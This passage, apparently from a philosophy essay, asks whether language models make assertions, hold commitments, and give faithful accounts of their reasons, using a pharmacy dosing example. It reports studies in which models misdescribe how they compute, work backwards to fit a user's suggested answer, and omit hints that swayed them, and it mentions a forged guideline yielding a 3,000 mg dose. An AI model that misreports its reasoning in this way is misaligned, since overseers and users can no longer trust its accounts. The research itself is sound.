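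This is a more serious objection to Simonelli than the one about statistics. If sapience requires sanctions and sanctions require feeling, then sapience can't exist without sentience, which Simonelli proposes it can. But sanctions may not have to hurt. The community with the hut might bar an offender from the weekly festival, and the doctor on the telephone lost his right to be believed about the dose, whether or not he minded. A company can't suffer, yet it makes contracts, and courts fine it for breaking them. Sambrotta could reply that fines work only because managers and shareholders dislike losing money. That is true, but the company still owes the fine. This suggests that something can be answerable without having feelings itself, though perhaps only if people around it have them.

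In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that to make assertions, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things and must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. They don't say that the sanctions must be painful. They think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, and that one trained further for accuracy may meet it but still fails the second. Sambrotta accepts both conditions but says that meeting both is not enough.

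The second condition explains what is odd about the mother's position at the counter. She can give the model's answer a bad rating, and the company may use the rating to train the next version, but the sanction would then fall on a successor rather than on the model that answered her. The condition does not permanently exclude machines. If customers could withdraw a particular system's permission to advise them, and this changed what the system did next, they would have a sanction of the festival kind.

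### In the game without playing it

Sambrotta reports a theory of *proxy assertion*, on which the model's answer would be someone else's assertion. A press secretary, for example, speaks for a minister, who has to answer for what the secretary says. Sambrotta rejects the theory for models because, in a typical conversation, we can't identify anyone on whose behalf the model speaks. This seems right about the model's answer on the dose. If the cabinet displayed a fixed message, we could trace it to whoever wrote it, but nobody at the company that made the model has ever considered this child.

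Fintan Mallory suggests instead that users of chatbots engage in make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears are interested in the bears, but people also use pretence to learn about real things. Someone who says that a town is on the heel of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot in order to tell us where the town is. Similarly, the mother may treat the words on the screen as if a knowledgeable speaker had written them, because this is a convenient way to get information from the system. Mallory's account explains why the words look so much like assertions. It is less good at explaining her anger if the figure turns out to be wrong, since she measured out 12.5 ml and gave it to her child without ever thinking of herself as pretending.

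Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne argue that a chatbot's outputs fall between assertion and non-assertion. They call these outputs *proto-assertions* and compare them with the utterances of young children who haven't fully learned what asserting involves. Sambrotta objects that a child has an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, while a model responds only to norms about which words go together. That objection depends on his premise about statistics and loses most of its force if the premise is false. A different objection is that a two-year-old's proto-assertions matter partly because she will soon make full assertions, whereas a model will not mature in this way, though its developers may replace it with a better one.

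The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, replying to critics who say that models merely shuffle symbols, says that LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it," a phrase quoted in the title of a blog post about him. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) offers a more definite account that fits the phrase well, in which models generate candidate moves in the game of giving reasons and people decide what standing those moves have. If a woman playing chess by post gets a suggestion from a computer, it becomes a move only when she sends it. On this account, the model's "300 mg" becomes a claim when the mother repeats it to her husband, and from then on she is the one who has to defend it.

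This describes very well how a careful person uses a model, but it fits less well when nobody looks at the output before it takes effect. If the pharmacy lets the model order stock and change labels, no moves are made besides the model's candidate moves.

Leighton doubts that there is a single right answer. He observes that most disputants agree that models' outputs license some inferences and block others, help people coordinate, and change in response to correction. The disagreement starts when a theory of meaning has a further requirement, such as an intention, a causal link to the world or a biological function, that rules models out. Leighton would add such a requirement only when it helps to explain something. He therefore counts models as genuine participants in linguistic practice, in the sense that they are *responsive* to norms, but he denies that they *own* norms. To own norms,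 they would have to treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

His advice is good if we want to explain how people get information from a model. But he presents accountability as an addition to a core that all the theories share, while for Brandom it is the core, because without commitments the model's sentences would have no inferential roles. The mother doesn't need a theory of meaning to care about accountability. She may be satisfied that the model is sensitive to the rules about doses and still want to know whom she can hold accountable for the figure it gave her.

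### Who told her 300 mg

Suppose she comes back the next day and types, "Yesterday you told me 300 mg, and you promised to remind me about the second dose." What does "you" refer to?

The speaker can hardly be the weights, which are a file of numbers. Thousands of conversations run on the same file at once, and while one gives this mother a figure of 300 mg, another may give 3,000 mg to somebody who has typed in a forged guideline. If the weights were the speaker, they would be committed to both figures at the same time, and to nearly every claim on most subjects. They are more like a person's knowledge of English, which lets her say contradictory things but doesn't assert any of them.

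A single conversation is a better candidate for the holder of a commitment. The model produces each answer from a text that includes its earlier ones, so the mother can question something it wrote ten minutes ago and have the model defend or correct it. Once she closes the window, though, nothing is left to answer her. This matters more for promises than for claims, because a speaker can make a claim just before it ceases to exist but has to survive to keep a promise. If the speaker exists only as long as the conversation lasts, it might have told her that the dose was 300 mg, but it could not have promised to remind her later.

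Developers also train a model to present a fairly stable character, or *persona*, with a name and a recognisable manner. Most users probably think they are talking to this persona. It outlasts any conversation, but unless someone gives it a memory, it can contradict what it said yesterday and have no way of finding out. In this respect it is more like an office, such as that of pharmacist, than a person. People do hold offices to promises. If Monday's pharmacist promised to put a bottle aside, the customer can expect Tuesday's pharmacist to produce it, because the pharmacy records such promises and makes its staff honour them. A persona with no such record is more like a character in a play, and Mallory's account suits it best.

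A long-running agent, which uses a model to pursue a task over days, can keep a record of its commitments. It can note on Monday that it will order more syrup by Friday, check the note on Thursday, and either place the order or report why it couldn't. If it failed, people could respond by taking away its access to the ordering system. So the agent has much of what it needs to hold a commitment. Its weakness is that somebody else controls its notes. If the operator deletes Monday's note, the agent breaks its promise without knowing it made one. People forget their promises too, but a decent person who sees proof that she made one will usually try to keep it. To hold commitments, an agent would have to be able to do the same. It is also unclear whether a promise survives if the operator replaces the underlying model with a newer one before the promise is due.

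In practice, the company is usually held responsible for what its chatbot says. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. It understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it rejected that idea. The ruling counts against Sambrotta's reason for rejecting proxy assertion, at least where a business puts a chatbot on its own website, because the law can treat the business as the principal even if nobody there had thought about what the chatbot would say.

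In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, answered to an Australian parliamentary hearing for what one of its agents had done in a case involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The fact that the company answered for the agent doesn't show whether the agent was itself answerable for anything. A hospital answers for its nurses, and a nurse can still lose her registration. A dog's owner also answers for the dog when it bites, but we don't think the dog has broken a commitment.

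Air Canada had to stand by what its chatbot told a passenger, much as if a clerk had said it, whereas OpenAI had to answer for what its agent did. A company can be responsible for an act without having made any of the claims that went with it. Suppose that an agent working for a hospital writes to a patient, "I will not open your records", and then opens them. The hospital may owe her an apology and compensation for the intrusion. But if nobody at the hospital made or authorised the promise, and the agent cannot make promises, then nobody has broken a promise to her.

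## Whether the reasons a model states produce its answers

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's agent why it opened the patient's records, and it answers that it was checking for allergies before ordering a drug. Even if the agent can't make promises, its answer can be a true or false account of what led it to open them. In one respect, researchers can check such accounts more easily in a model than in a person, because they can record the numbers inside the model as it runs, change some of them and run it again.

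This suggests testing a stated reason by changing whatever represents it inside the model. It is the model's motivating reason only if the answer would then change in the way the reason implies. The model at the fifth pharmacy's counter gives a dose of 300 mg and cites the child's weight of 20 kg. If the weight is its reason, then changing its internal record of the weight to 25 kg, without changing the mother's message, should produce an answer of 375 mg. If the answer became 412 mg or gibberish, we would know only that the change had disturbed the model.

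The mother ran a rougher version of the test when she typed in the corrected weight. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the prompt when the change altered the answer and omits it when it didn't. This version of the test requires no access to the model's internals, but it can't show how the weight affects the answer.

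Both versions can mislead if the model has two routes to the same answer. Suppose it has also memorised that children described like this one get 300 mg. Changing its record of the weight might then leave the answer at 300 mg, even though it did the multiplication. A researcher would have to block the memorised route before treating the unchanged answer as evidence that the stated reason didn't produce it.

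### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and worked out which features influenced which. They found that the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

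When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation too, they found the same features active as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments improved its answers, so its explanation didn't have to match its method.

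The explanation is partly right, since the last digit of the answer does depend on the 6 and the 9. It would also fully answer a different question, which is why 95 is correct. People also confuse how they reached an answer with why it is correct. For example, a pharmacist who knows by heart that a 20 kg child gets 300 mg may recite the multiplication when a trainee asks how she got the figure.

The researchers also intervened on the last-digit route. The same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. We can use arithmetic to predict this wrong final digit, since 9 plus 9 is 18, whereas Husserl thought that an explanation of how a calculating machine works would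 refer to mechanics and not to arithmetic.

In another experiment, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get the user's answer. The written steps present 0.8 as the reason for 4, but the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved it away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. When the problem used a square root that the model could calculate, it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

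These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The tracing also relies on a copy that only approximates the model, so the interventions on the model itself are better evidence.

### Hints that models don't mention

We can also add a hint to a question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints to 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people. These figures depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave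 rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But the difference may not show suppression, because a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. A keyword search may also fail to distinguish an admission of influence from a passing mention of the hint.

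In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked models to explain their answers after giving them. Each question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, adding this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

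It is odd that the models left the expert out of their explanations, because an expert's opinion is usually a good reason to believe something. Perhaps explanations in their training text tend to discuss the question rather than who else has answered it.

Someone can give her real reason without mentioning everything that influenced her. Suppose the careful pharmacist is about to write 330 mg when a colleague says, "Surely it's 300?" She checks her multiplication and finds a slip. If she later cites only the multiplication, she has given her real reason, though she wouldn't have found the slip without the colleague. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

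This defence is less convincing for hints that always point to a wrong answer, but it could still be right, since bad considerations can also influence a thinker. To test it, we would have to change the hint to name a different wrong option. If the model switches to that option and explains it just as fluently, the considerations in the first explanation probably had little influence on its answer. In any case, people who monitor a model's written reasoning can't assume that it mentions everything that influenced the answer.

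### Stockings and photographs

People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they often infer a plausible cause, just as an onlooker would.

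In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

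*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found out which of two options the model preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other option. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they instead started its answer with a factual mistake or an opinion that plainly didn't fit the person described, it argued for the error only 3% of the time, so it wasn't just agreeing with whatever came before.

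Misreporting a reason doesn't show that one had none. The man with the photographs may well have chosen the first woman because of her smile. His remark about earrings is false as an account of his choice, but he could still have had a reason for it. The shoppers are a harder case, since none of them thought that being on the right counted in a pair's favour. The pair's position explains their choice in the way that jealousy explains what Othello did, without being the reason for which they chose. But it may have influenced them by making the last pair they handled *feel* softer. If so, a shopper who said she chose it for its softness gave her motivating reason, even though the pair was no softer than the others.

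An animal can also act on what it has learned without reporting anything, as Griffin the parrot seemed to do. Although Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds, its answer still depends in the right way on the two numbers. So a false report of the reason for an answer isn't evidence that there was no reason.

If someone would give the same account of his reasons whatever had moved him, we can't learn his reasons by asking him. Even an accurate account may come from general knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to reverse their own verdict on it. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This is good evidence that models can identify what their verdicts depend on, but it doesn't show how they do it. Anyone who knows that "delightful" makes a review positive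 can guess which word to change to reverse almost any reader's verdict, and a model may make the same guess about itself without consulting anything inside it.

### Whether a model can report its own states

To rule out guesses of this kind, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the internal state that the model was supposed to report. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model, added it while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A report counts as *grounded* if a different internal state would have led to a different report.

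Even at the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The model had to report the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result. However, Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the details it added, such as how the thought felt.

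One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness in reverse, because he in effect changed the record of what the model had intended, whereas Johansson's team changed what people had apparently chosen. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and when asked about it, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own. It seems to have checked its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant to say the word.

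Other studies suggest that such reports are less informative than they seem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that detection was strongest when the model was acting in the assistant role it had learned in later training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that learned to detect injected concepts and correctly reported "volcano", which nobody had injected during its training.

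Ordinary self-reports do worse. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a model's reports about its internal state changed with the wording of the situation while the state itself stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) holds that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The injection experiments are evidence against this, because a model with no access could hardly name one in five injected concepts without a single false alarm. But noticing an injected concept is much easier than knowing why one gave a certain answer, which these experiments didn't test.

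### From a spider to an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to testing whether a model's stated reasons produce its answers. For each word, the researchers looked for a pattern of activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes a model more likely to produce that word at some point. They could then use these patterns to see which words were active inside the model and to swap one for another.

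Researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. After the swap, the model ranked the predicted answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

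The pattern for "spider" might have contained a trace of "eight", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. But swapping the animal worked only when the researchers did it earlier in the model's processing than they had to when swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number of legs. If the model explained its answer by saying that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, that explanation would pass the test whenever the swap works.

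The same method shows how a report can go wrong. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the representation that changed the model's reports about the language did not control which language it wrote in. In a similar experiment, swapping numbers changed the line length the model reported from 46 characters to 65, but the model still broke the line in the same place.

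This may help to explain the example of adding 36 and 59. Swaps between small numbers often failed, possibly because the models do simple arithmetic outside the activity they draw on for their reports. If so, a model could add correctly while giving a wrong account of how it does so, just as a cyclist can keep her balance while wrongly saying that she leans away from the side she is falling towards.

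One case from the same research resembles the pharmacy's. A user mentions having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol. While the model is still reading the message, words such as "safe" are active after the smaller dose and "dangerous" after the larger one. If the model then warns the user, this doesn't establish that it does so because the dose is dangerous, since the researchers only observed these words and didn't swap them. "Spanish" was also active while the model continued the Spanish passage, yet changing it made no difference. Similarly, when the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 choose the option it had turned down, the word "BUT" became active and the model usually argued for the option anyway. To find out whether danger is the model's reason for the warning, they would have to replace "dangerous" with "safe" and see whether the warning disappears.

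The researchers did run a test of this sort on ethical concepts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what to write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its conduct then improved on tasks without interruptions, and internal patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active as it worked. When the researchers removed these patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. This is some evidence that the concepts a model would cite can influence what it does. It doesn't show which consideration influenced the model in any particular task, because a reason would be more specific than the word "honest", such as the fact that a user is about to rely on a false figure.

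### What passing the test would prove

A positive result would show that the content of a state has a causal effect on the answer. The meaning of the words Dretske's soprano sang made no difference to the glass, but "ant" produces a different answer from "spider", and that answer is right for ants. This is the kind of evidence that Davidson's causal account of reasons calls for. Dretske's account of structuring causes would also lead us to expect it if training connected the state to the answer because of what the state indicated.

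Researchers need good controls to establish even this much. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in one model that very accurately matched which option the expert had named. Altering it affected the model's explanation more than altering a random pattern of similar shape. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had little to do with that choice. Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes only that the expert's influence on the explanation is "not established", since the explanation might depend on the expert in some way that the experiment missed.

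Passing the test also wouldn't show that the reason was good. The pharmacy's model could accurately state that it got 3,000 mg from a dosing rule, even if the rule was forged.

It also wouldn't show that the model was answerable for its answer. The pharmacy cabinet with a built-in scale passes the test easily. If an engineer changes the weight stored in its memory from 20 to 25 kg, the highest dose it allows goes up from 300 to 375 mg, as the dosing rule predicts. If the cabinet also displayed the weight and the rule whenever it locked, the display would be a more accurate account of its behavior than most people can give of theirs, but the cabinet still couldn't answer a customer who objected.

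A speaker's commitments don't depend on passing the test either. The doctor on the telephone was committed to 3,000 mg, although the figure came from a slip of the pen. If language models can hold commitments at all, a model that states it carried the 1 must defend or withdraw that statement when someone shows it the trace.
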